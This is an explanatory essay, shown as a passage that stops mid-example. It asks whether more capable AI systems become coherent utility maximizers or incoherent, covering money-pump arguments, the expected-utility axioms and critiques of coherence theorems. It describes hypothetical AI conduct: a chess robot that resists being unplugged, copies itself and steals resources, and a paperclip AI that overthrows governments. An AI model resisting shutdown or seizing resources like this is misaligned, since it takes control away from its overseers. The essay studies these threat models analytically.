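# Whether more capable AI systems become more coherent or more of a hot mess

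## What capability and coherence mean in this dispute

AI safety researchers disagree about how AI systems' behavior changes as they become able to do harder tasks. Some expect capable systems to settle on one set of goals and pursue it steadily. Others expect them to grow less consistent, as people and large institutions often contradict themselves. The disagreement matters for predicting how AI is likely to go wrong, because a system with a fixed wrong goal does a different kind of damage from one with no fixed goal.

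Suppose a shopkeeper puts an AI system in charge of the electricity bill, and the system switches off the freezers every night. The bill falls and the stock spoils, but the system keeps doing this because its only goal is a low bill. Suppose a different system turns the heating down on Monday, turns it up on Tuesday and spends Wednesday redesigning the price labels. This also costs the shopkeeper money, but no goal, good or bad, explains the system's actions.

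Writers on AI risk have described more dramatic versions of both failures. In a 2008 lecture, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a carelessly designed chess robot that would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, all in order to play chess. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the aimless failure with an imagined AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

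Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, hold that capable agents face pressure to behave as if they were maximizing a single consistent utility function, which scores outcomes numerically. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) proposes instead that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

Each claim has qualifications that its opponents sometimes omit. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, was writing about systems that improve themselves, and he described the drives he predicted as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, granted that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. He concluded that if humans cannot catch a powerful machine defeating its own aims, its behavior will look to them as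 if it fits a utility function, at least approximately. Sohl-Dickstein described a trend toward incoherence among existing animals, people, institutions and machine learning models, and he allowed that a sufficiently intelligent entity might examine its own behavior and reverse the trend. Such a trend among today's systems could therefore coexist with a pull toward consistency in much stronger ones.

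### Capability

Capability means how hard a task a system can do. Researchers measure it by a model's scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), by how long the tasks it can finish would take a skilled human, or by how much computation went into training it. The crudest measure is model size, which is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model. Hägele and colleagues used size to compare models in the Qwen3 family, which share one design and have up to 32 billion parameters, but called it an imperfect proxy for intelligence.

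Sohl-Dickstein uses the word "intelligence", but he told the people who ranked entities for him that he meant capability, and that they should ignore how effectively an entity used it. Lauro Langosco, replying to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, instead wanted to measure how good an entity is at getting more of what it wants in the world. Capability in this sense requires some coherence, because an agent that keeps undoing its own work gets less of what it wants. Under this definition, it is harder for an entity to be more capable but less coherent.

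Sohl-Dickstein had a rough formula for the same worry. He suggested that an entity's effective capability is about equal to its raw capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. An entity can therefore become more effective while becoming less coherent. For example, if its raw capability doubles while the fraction falls by a quarter, its effective capability still rises by half.

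### Utility, expected utility and transitivity

The vocabulary in the case for utility maximization comes from economics. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. Omohundro introduced the idea with a robot that likes both chess and checkers. Before each move it has to decide which game to play, so it needs some way of weighing one against the other, which the numbers provide.

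The numbers in a utility function need not exist anywhere inside the agent. Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and there are no options in between. His choices are then equally consistent with a price of $510,000 or $590,000 per life. He may never think of a price, and may find it obscene to put one on a life. A utility function in this sense describes what someone does. Its scale is also arbitrary, because multiplying all the numbers by 9.2 gives a function that describes the same choices.

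Most choices have uncertain results, and expected utility deals with those. To find it, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. In Yudkowsky's example a trader values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. Someone offers, in exchange for one apple, to flip a fair coin and pay one orange on heads or three plums on tails. Measured in apples, the gamble is worth

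0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75,

which beats the one apple the trader gives up. Here either result is better than an apple, so the trader could have said yes without the sum. If tails paid a single plum, the gamble would be worth 1.25 apples. The trader should still accept, even though half the time the trader will end up with something worth less than the apple. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest such total.

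Numbers can describe an agent's preferences only if the preferences can be ranked. The part of this requirement that matters most in this dispute is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores can match those preferences, because onions would need a higher score than their own. Omohundro's example is someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. That person will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without reaching anywhere they consider better. Such preference cycles also expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds individually acceptable but that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

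Transitivity doesn't determine what an agent prefers. Three pizza toppings can be strictly ranked in six ways, and a diner can hold any of these rankings without their preferences forming a cycle. Transitivity also doesn't require a goal to be good for anyone else. The chess robot could have perfectly transitive preferences, and that consistency is much of what makes it frightening.

### Why a language model gives different answers to the same question

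The experiments in this dispute mostly use large language models, and the same model can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, repeats with new probabilities that take the chosen token into account, so an early pick can determine the rest of a reply. If a reply has a 60 percent chance of opening with "Yes" and a 40 percent chance of opening with "No", about four runs in ten will open with "No", and most of those will probably go on to defend it. Operators can set the software to always pick the most likely token, which removes most of this variation, but in ordinary use they usually leave some randomness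 in.

The wording of the prompt can also change a model's output, because the probabilities depend on all the text so far. When two answers are almost equally likely, changing a phrase or reordering a list can change which one the model gives, even if a human reader would think the two prompts meant the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein gave this as one of his reasons for doubting that language models pursue hidden goals. He observed that when they misbehave, the misbehavior tends to depend on details of phrasing and on the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws.

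Developers train many recent models to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and reasoning length is the number of tokens in that chain. The model samples each token at random, so two runs may take different approaches in the first few lines and never converge. But a long chain also gives the model room to correct mistakes, so researchers have to measure how much the final answers vary rather than infer it from the number of tokens.

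Hägele and colleagues tested these sources of variation by giving the same model each question at least 30 times in most of their tests, with a new seed for every run. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, they also changed the worked examples before the question. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, responded differently in nearly every run to one safety question about disconnection. The researchers also observed that rerunning a failed prompt often produces a good answer.

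Rerunning the week is a rough way to tell the shopkeeper's two systems apart. The system that aims for a low bill switches off the freezers again, while the other does something new. But the test can mislead in both directions. A system might describe its plan in different words each time and still switch off the freezers. A model can also repeat the same mistake in all 30 runs because it learned a false fact in training, rather than because it is pursuing a goal.

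### The square of intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein drew the dispute as a square, with intelligence on the horizontal axis and coherence on the vertical axis, and gave an example of a machine for each corner.

A thermostat sits in the upper left corner, where coherence is high and intelligence is low, because it only ever does one thing. The upper right corner holds the extremely intelligent and extremely coherent machine that worries Omohundro and Yudkowsky. The stock example is an AI whose owner asks for as many paperclips as possible, and which concludes that the best way to make them is to overthrow governments and cover the planet in factories. Systems in the lower left are weak and erratic, like a chatbot too small to stay on topic from one sentence to the next. Systems in the lower right are very intelligent but incoherent. Sohl-Dickstein suspects that AI is heading toward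 that corner, and he thinks people have already gone some way in that direction, because they seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet yet they change their objectives and sabotage their own plans.

Sohl-Dickstein coined the word "supercoherence" for behavior far more coherent than that of any human or human institution. He objected that the usual story of AI catastrophe depends on an unstated assumption that a machine which becomes superintelligent will also become supercoherent. Several readers denied that the story requires so strong an assumption. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critique of his essay, gives the example of a United States Congress with the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. Congress came out as one of the least coherent organizations in Sohl-Dickstein's survey, but the critique argues that it would still pursue the things that help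 with most goals.

One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objected that a thermostat appears to pursue goals only in the narrow setting its makers had in mind. Elsewhere, it still responds to temperature, whether or not this warms a room. Langosco thought that people call simple things coherent because they are easy to describe. For example, a ball rolling downhill fits the description "minimizes its potential energy" very well. Another commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The thirsty oak will never pull the lever, and a rat might, yet the oak seems more coherent than the rat because a simpler model is enough to predict it.

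In the broad sense, coherence is the degree to which behavior fits the pursuit of one self-consistent set of goals. Researchers have used the word for several different properties, and much of the dispute depends on which one a given writer means. A rock, for example, can count as coherent or incoherent depending on the definition. Hägele and colleagues measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that changes from run to run. A critic complained in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that this makes a rock extremely coherent, since it does the same thing every time. But a commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's essay argued that a rock fails the standard axioms of expected utility because it has no complete ranking of outcomes to maximize.

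## The argument that capable agents become utility maximizers

Omohundro meant his 2008 argument to cover AI systems of any design, including neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, whether or not anyone had programmed a utility function into them. He and Yudkowsky claim that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will lose things it values. Those losses give the agent, its makers or its rivals a reason to change it. The mathematics behind this claim comes from 1940s economics.

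### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit expected utility maximization if its preferences meet four conditions, or axioms. The axioms apply to gambles, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. Suppose the prizes are a car, a bicycle and an umbrella, and the agent prefers the car to the bicycle and the bicycle to the umbrella.

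- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: the agent's preferences don't form a cycle, so it also prefers the car to the umbrella.
- Continuity: there is some chance of the car, with the umbrella otherwise, that the agent finds exactly as good as a certain bicycle. No prize is so wonderful that even the tiniest chance of it beats everything else.
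- Independence: since the agent prefers the bicycle to the umbrella, it also prefers a coin flip between the bicycle and the car to a coin flip between the umbrella and the car. In Demski's summary of the axioms, putting a better prize into a gamble can't make the gamble worth less.

For any agent that satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent that maximizes expected utility satisfies the axioms.

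The proof includes a method for finding the utilities. The car has a utility of 1 and the umbrella a utility of 0. The agent chooses between a guaranteed bicycle and a gamble that gives it the car with some probability and the umbrella otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the car is 30 percent, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3. A coin flip between the bicycle and the umbrella is then as good as a 15 percent chance of the car, because 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. An agent that could have a 20 percent chance of the car instead should take it. Every gamble over these prizes is equivalent to some chance of the car, and the agent picks the gamble with the highest equivalent chance. Multiplying utilities by probabilities therefore follows from the axioms.

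But the proof doesn't show why anyone should obey the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to do that. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) uses them in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend all four axioms. He considers his arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling but claims less for continuity. Completeness is still contentious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality doesn't require anyone to have a preference between every two options.

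### How a preference cycle costs money

Suppose a diner prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions, and would pay $1 to act on each preference. The diner starts with a slice of mushroom pizza and $100. A waiter offers to exchange the mushroom slice for pineapple for $1, and the diner accepts. The diner then pays another dollar to exchange pineapple for onion, and a third to exchange onion for mushroom. The diner now has mushroom pizza again and $97.

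The diner's tastes haven't changed, so the waiter can start again. After 33 rounds the diner has a slice of mushroom pizza and $1.

The waiter needs to charge for only one swap. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the diner pays a penny for the pineapple and gets the other two exchanges free, but still ends up a penny poorer with the same pizza. Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that few people care enough about toppings to pay, and suggested imagining a stronger preference, such as not wanting your house to burn down. He also pointed out that the penny can stand for the time the diner loses to the swaps.

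The diner could have done better by refusing every offer. Decision theorists call such a plan a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan is certain to do better. But the simple pump assumes a shortsighted diner. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agent in such stories treats each choice as its last, when it could look at the whole series of offers before accepting any.

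### How a violation of independence costs money

An agent whose preferences have no cycles can still lose money by violating independence. Yudkowsky shows this with a slightly altered version of an experiment called the Allais paradox. One group of people chooses between $1 million for certain and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, and most take the certain million. A separate group chooses between a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of $5 million, and most take the chance of $5 million.

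No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the choice of the certain million means that

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million).

The choice of the 45 percent chance means that

0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million).

Doubling both sides of the second line gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first. Caution about money doesn't explain the contradiction. A person may reasonably value the first million far more than the next four, but should then take the smaller prize in both cases. Trying for the larger prize is better in both cases if the extra $4 million adds more than one-ninth as much value as the first million did.

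Yudkowsky turns the contradiction into a loss by imagining a switch with positions A and B. The switch starts at A, and in a minute someone will flip a coin. The player gets nothing if the coin lands heads. On tails, the player gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90 percent chance of $5 million if it is at B.

Before the flip, position A is a 50 percent chance of $1 million and position B is a 45 percent chance of $5 million. A player with the usual preferences pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player must now choose between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, and pays another penny to move the switch back to A, where it started, for a total loss of two cents. If the coin lands heads, the player has lost one cent. Either way, the player would have done better to leave the switch alone.

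Yudkowsky accepted that certainty helps people who have plans to make, but his player has only a minute. He also accepted that people may value the feeling of certainty for its own sake, and that this doesn't fit expected utility theory. But he questioned whether a minute of that feeling is worth giving up a chance at another $4 million. His answer allows that a person might value the feeling that much, but it is harder to see why a machine built to handle investments would.

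### From particular losses to a general claim

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In most real decisions an agent has to supply its own, and similar arguments try to show that these must also follow rules. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and a 70 percent chance of landing tails. If they are offered 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in exchange for one apple, they will value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they will accept and lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands. If their probabilities for all the possible results instead add up to only 0.9, they will refuse to trade one apple for a guaranteed 1.1, because they will value the 1.1 apples at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

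Yudkowsky thinks examples like these belong to a large family of results that all point to expected utility. The *Coherence theorems* page on Arbital, a reference site he contributed to, gives the general form, which is that an agent must be using a dominated strategy if no consistent ranking of outcomes can account for its behavior. *There are no coherence theorems*, a critique, quotes a blunter version from the claim's supporters, that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources.

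Yudkowsky wrote that a mathematician wouldn't count anything in his essay as a proof, and described his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. For the real argument, he pointed to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he said he didn't know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, any rule for acting on observations either matches the behavior of an agent that updates its probabilities in the standard way or does strictly worse than some rule that does match.

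### Self-repair

The prediction that capable AI systems will become utility maximizers requires more than a proof that inconsistent agents incur losses. It also requires some process that makes systems more consistent in response to those losses, and supporters of the prediction have suggested several.

Omohundro's argument relied mainly on self-repair. He expected powerful systems to modify their own software and hardware, because a single improvement would benefit them for as long as they exist. An accidental change to their goals would do harm for just as long. He imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or a malicious arsonist, and then works against what it used to want. A system that sees this danger has reason to study itself and make its goals clear before it modifies itself. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro predicted that such systems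 would represent their goals as utility functions.

A system that examines itself this closely could also discover its own preference cycles. These cycles waste resources by the system's own standards, so it has an incentive to remove them unless the repair would take too many resources. Omohundro thought that many such repairs would eventually turn the system into the rational agent of economics.

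He also doubted that developers could prevent self-modification. A system barred from editing its code might build another program to run the altered version, and a system given a disgust at changing itself would treat the disgust as another obstacle. He cited the human self-improvement industry, which he valued at $8 billion, as a sign of how natural the urge is. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical reading of his paper, replies that some people have no such urge and that this should count as evidence against him. It also identifies the step to a utility function as a key assumption. A system could remove all the cycles in its preferences without writing down a utility function.

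### Training and competition

A system that never examines itself might still become more consistent if people keep the consistent systems and discard the rest. Omohundro described this happening in markets and in nature. Traders look for people who will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose, and take money from them. Competing species exploit each other's irrational behavior, which natural selection then tends to remove.

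Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) extended the idea to AI developers. Developers who design systems to succeed, or who select the successful ones, have an incentive to make them more coherent. For example, a purchasing agent that buys a part, pays a fee to return it and then buys it again will complete fewer orders on its budget. Training that rewards completed orders should weaken this habit, even if the developers have never heard of money pumps and the agent has no concept of them.

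Grace noted that makers may want to change an AI system even if its preferences are internally consistent. Suppose an owner won't pay $13 for a red ball, but the owner's AI values red balls more on Tuesdays and buys one for $15. The AI's preferences are consistent, but the owner and the AI together could have done better, so the owner has a reason to correct the AI.

Omohundro argued that markets and evolution put pressure only on the irrational behavior that competitors are currently exploiting. The same should hold for training. An inconsistency that never reduces a model's reward on its training tasks can persist indefinitely, and may show up only when someone uses the model for something new.

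### Planning with limited resources

Yudkowsky's hospital administrator shows why some consistency may come with competence itself, with no need for a rival or for self-repair. The administrator in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* can pay $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 for a dialysis machine that saves three people. Suppose ten wards each need such a machine. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30. To save as many lives as possible, he has to spend as if a life had roughly the same price everywhere in the hospital. (The price is only rough because some purchases are too large to fit what is left of the budget.)

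The argument also works when the things an agent wants have no common unit. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with one orange and five apples, three fewer apples than she started with. She treated an orange as worth four apples, then two, then three. If she had kept to any one of these prices, she would have refused at least one of the trades.

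Long tasks involve many trades like Alice's. Suppose an agent managing a building project pays $50 in the morning to save an hour of work, then spends an hour in the afternoon to save $10. It has lost $40 and gained no time. An agent that worked like this for months could run out of money before finishing the building. On this view, a system that reliably finishes long projects must already make fairly consistent trade-offs, so by pushing for systems that can do longer tasks, the AI industry is also pushing for more consistent ones.

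This may be the most persuasive argument about present systems, because it doesn't require them to redesign themselves. But it supports a narrower conclusion. The project agent needs a steady exchange rate between money and time while building the house. It doesn't need the same rate on its next project unless the two projects share a budget, and it doesn't need any goal that lasts beyond the task. An agent with plenty of spare money can also afford to waste some.

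### A pressure rather than a necessity

Grace was answering Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued that expected utility maximization rules out no behavior, since some utility function fits anything an agent might do. She agreed, but argued that the theorems are still relevant because they can make some kinds of behavior more likely without ruling any out. She therefore preferred to talk about incentives and forces for coherence.

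Her reply depends on what the agent actually wants. She imagined an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 a week, which adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 would have bought. An observer could excuse the assistant by supposing that it wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and more money, it has failed by its own standards and has a reason to change.

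She made the same point with two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second car is likely to drive off once the couple inside agree. Omohundro had similarly traced the irrationality of many systems to conflicts between parts that are each rational on their own.

Grace also gave reasons to expect such changes to lead toward recognizable goals. An agent that corrects itself will probably end up with goals close to its original ones, but with less conflict between them. If it sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes 15, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. A more consistent agent also wastes less effort. A company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities spends much of its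 effort undoing earlier work, while one that keeps to a single plan gets further. She offered these as plausible hypotheses.

She was equally cautious about how strong the force is. Hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and people still insist on their inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox. Computers might change faster, because the difficulty of repairing incoherence depends on the machinery doing the repair, and they have already quickly matched some abilities that took humans far longer to develop. Other forces could also favor incoherence, as when hypocrisy helps a social animal. Some systems may not face the pressure at all, since AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices can thwart.

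### What the argument predicts

If the pressure is strong enough to matter, more capable systems should have fewer preference cycles. Researchers can look for cycles by asking a model to choose between many pairs of options and checking whether its answers fit a single ranking. Which cycles should disappear depends on the explanation. Self-repair should remove many kinds of cycles, but only in systems able to inspect and alter themselves. Training should remove those that reduce reward, and planning should remove those that waste a resource the task depends on. A capable model that has cyclic preferences among vacation spots but never wastes its budget would count against self-repair more than against the other two.

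More capable systems should also have more stable goals. Omohundro expected almost every advanced system to protect its utility function, because a future version with different goals would stop serving the present ones. He allowed a few exceptions. A system might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage, or adopt a desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, and reveal it to deter rivals from attacking. Another exception is an agent whose only goal is to have a different goal. Outside such cases, a more capable system should be harder to distract from a long task or to talk out of its aim.

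A third prediction is that failures should become more systematic. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it can't win games while it is off, and it would have the same reason to resist every time the situation was repeated. If capable systems fail mostly by competently pursuing the wrong goals, they should fail in the same way on repeated runs. Bias should then make up a growing share of their errors, relative to variance, as systems become more capable. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Grace don't put the prediction in these terms, and it follows less directly from their arguments than the other two predictions do, because an agent can have perfectly consistent preferences and still make unpredictable mistakes when a problem is too hard for it.

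## What coherence theorems prove about real agents

Critics of the prediction accept von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem but deny that it shows what a capable AI system will do. Rohin Shah, the researcher Grace was answering, argues that any behavior fits some utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can violate one of the axioms without losing anything it values. Others doubt that the losses from violating the axioms would be large enough to change a machine.

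### A utility function for every behavior

Shah's argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) starts from an agent's policy, which specifies what the agent would do after every possible history of events. For any policy, Shah defines a utility function that awards a point each time the agent does what the policy prescribes:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

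The agent scores a point at every step, and an agent that acted differently would score less. The first agent therefore maximizes U, whatever it does.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. If it twitches left, left and then right, it scores three points under U, while a robot that twitched left three times would score only two. Nobody can exploit the robot, but Shah finds it hard to see it as having any preferences in the ordinary sense.

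The same trick rescues the diner with the cyclic tastes. Perhaps the diner wanted exactly that evening, including the swaps and the missing penny.

The trick works because the theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are states of the world at one moment, such as which slice is on the plate and how much money is in the wallet, the diner's choices form a cycle. But if outcomes are whole histories, the diner never faces the same option twice, so no cycle can appear. Most of the axioms also concern gambles, which don't exist in a world where every action has a known result. Shah notes that the axioms then require little more than transitivity, which an observer can always satisfy by ranking the history the agent chose above the others.

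This weakens the usual warning that a powerful machine with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. A function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest might mistakenly assign 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. That function is slightly wrong, but the harm from the error is minor. Shah also points out that Omohundro's argument for dangerous drives begins by defining an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish in the world. The danger comes from those goals, and the theorem doesn't show that an AI has them.

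A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would have reason to secure spare parts and electricity, and to stop people from switching it off. A motor wired to a random number generator has no such reason, although the two machines might behave alike for a while.

Shah agrees that nobody would build an intelligent machine that only twitches. But this is a fact about people, and he thinks anyone who predicts goal-directed AI has to rely on such facts. He also expects that an agent with an explicit utility function inside it would usually pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

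### Utilities over final states

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) by restricting the agent to caring only about the final state it reaches. The agent moves through a series of states, and each action has a single known result.

Imagine a robot in a building with a kitchen, a hall and a garage. It can move from any room to any other at each step, and all that matters is where it is at midnight. Suppose the robot always stays in the room where it starts. When it starts in the kitchen, it could go to the garage but doesn't. If it is acting optimally, this means that

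V(kitchen) ≥ V(garage).

When it starts in the garage, it could go to the kitchen but doesn't, so

V(garage) ≥ V(kitchen).

The two rooms must therefore have equal value. The same reasoning applies to the hall, so the robot is behaving optimally only if it has no preference about where it ends up.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that no goal that prefers some final states to others can explain an agent's behavior if and only if the agent's inconsistent choices link all the final states together. A robot that always leaves the garage but chooses inconsistently between staying in the kitchen and staying in the hall doesn't meet this condition, because its inconsistency involves only two of the rooms. Its behavior can still be explained by a goal, such as one that values the kitchen and the hall at 1 and the garage at 0.

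The proof doesn't involve trades or anyone trying to take the robot's money. It also extends to nearly optimal agents, for which the values of the linked states must be close rather than equal. Wentworth and Lorell say that people who object that everything maximizes some utility function usually don't know what coherence means. They make an exception for Shah, who told them he knew the objection was misleading in isolation and had used it to make a different point.

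But the restriction to final states is essential. If the robot could also earn rewards along the way, Shah's construction would work again and every policy would be optimal for some set of rewards. The theorem therefore constrains an agent's behavior only when the agent acts now for the sake of something later. It also leaves out uncertainty, which Wentworth and Lorell consider its most important limitation. The proof fails if the agent isn't sure which state it is in, and most real agents aren't sure.

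A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to have one of these restricted utility functions. The commenter complained that people switch between two claims. The first, that an observer can represent a system as a utility maximizer, is hard to dispute. The second, that the system will work like one internally or will maximize something that makes it dangerous, needs its own argument.

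Training provides part of that argument. Developers often reward AI agents for results, such as code that passes its tests, which is a good reason to expect these agents to care about outcomes. But developers can also reward conduct. The shopkeeper could train a system to lower the electricity bill but never switch off a freezer without approval. If the system broke this rule one night and nothing spoiled, it would still rank that night below one when it followed the rule and ended up with the same bill and stock. This system has consistent preferences about histories, and it is more useful to the shopkeeper than one that cares only about the bill.

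### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's objection applies even if everyone agrees on what the outcomes are. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he reviewed the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found none that proves an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that people whose probabilities don't add up can face guaranteed losses, but these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had offered as the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

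One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title straightforwardly wrong and said that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness.

Thornley argues that completeness doesn't follow from the fact that an agent offered two options has to do something, because the agent may take one without having ranked them. Slightly improving one option tests whether the agent is indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains $11. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg may not create one. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps can't be an expected utility maximizer, because no pair of numbers can represent two options that stay unranked when one of them improves.

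A gap in a collector's preferences can also cost money. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The collector prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either.

1. The collector has A. A dealer offers B in exchange, and the collector accepts, since A is not better than B.
2. The dealer then offers A-minus in exchange for B. The collector accepts again, since B is not better than A-minus.

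The collector started with an egg and a dollar and now has only the egg. Refusing both trades would have been better.

The diner with cyclic tastes preferred each new slice, so the diner's preferences required every swap. The collector's preferences allowed both trades but didn't require them, so the collector could have refused either one without giving up anything preferable.

Thornley uses this freedom to block the loss. His rule is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. The collector can still trade A for B but must then refuse A-minus, because it is worse than the A the collector gave up. The collector keeps the album, which the collector considers no worse than A.

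The rule won't force a collector who plans ahead and knows which trades are coming into a bad choice later on. Suppose the collector has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, where B is worse than A and C is worse than B. The rule forbids B, so the collector would have to take C despite preferring B. But C is also worse than A, by transitivity, so a collector who saw this choice coming would have kept A. Thornley's proof therefore assumes that the agent has transitive preferences, knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. An agent that lacks this knowledge may still lose something, but Thornley would attribute the loss to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

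### Gustafsson's defense of completeness

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume the fourth axiom, completeness. Thornley concludes that if completeness fails, these arguments don't establish the other three axioms either.

Gustafsson would reject Thornley's rule because he holds that an agent's rational choice depends only on what it can still get. Suppose two people with the same tastes each have the album, and a dealer offers each of them the egg alone in exchange. Under Thornley's rule, the one who found the album in an attic may accept, but the one who traded the egg and a dollar for it must refuse. They have the same options, so it seems odd that how they got the album, which neither can change, should determine whether they may accept.

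This is a serious point about rationality, but it matters less for predicting what machines will do. A machine can keep a record of what it has turned down and follow the rule, whether or not the rule is rational. To predict that the gaps in its preferences will disappear, we need a reason to think training or self-repair would remove them rather than add the record. One possible reason is that a complete ranking is simpler. But ranking every pair of outcomes may take more computation than it is worth, and a model that learns from people may pick up their gaps along with their preferences.

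Even an agent whose preferences stay incomplete may face other constraints. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) examine one in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose a coin flip determines what is in two boxes, and the collector must pick a box without seeing how the coin landed.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | egg | album |
| Sweetened box | album and $1 | egg and $1 |

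Both boxes give an even chance of an egg or an album, and the sweetened box always adds a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson argue that the collector is rationally required to prefer the sweetened box. Taking either may seem reasonable, because however the coin lands, the collector can't rank the contents of the two boxes. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, adding a dollar can settle a choice between gambles on the egg and the album even when it can't settle the choice between the egg and the album themselves.

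### Whether the gaps would close

Wentworth and Lorell argued that agents with preferential gaps pursue strictly dominated strategies. Sami Petersen set out to refute this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He wanted to know whether such agents could be competent, because Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to design an AI that would willingly let people shut it down.

Petersen's rule applies to plans rather than single trades. At each choice, the agent considers the plans it currently finds acceptable and rules out any that were worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. He proved that an agent following this rule avoids both the losses its preferences would compel and those they would merely permit. The result doesn't require fully transitive preferences, only that no cycle contains a strict preference. It also covers uncertain outcomes, and it holds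 for agents that plan in several different ways. An agent can make a new plan at each step, predict its own later choices and work backward from them, or commit to a plan and carry it out. (If the agent makes a new plan at each step, the result under uncertainty also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward.)

A harder question is whether an agent that avoids these losses ends up acting as if its preferences were complete. Suppose two trustees manage an estate and must agree on every trade. One cares only about jewelry and the other only about family keepsakes. Tomorrow a dealer will visit and flip a coin. The dealer will offer them a fine ring in exchange for an unimportant letter if it lands heads, or a treasured diary in exchange for a cheap brooch if it lands tails.

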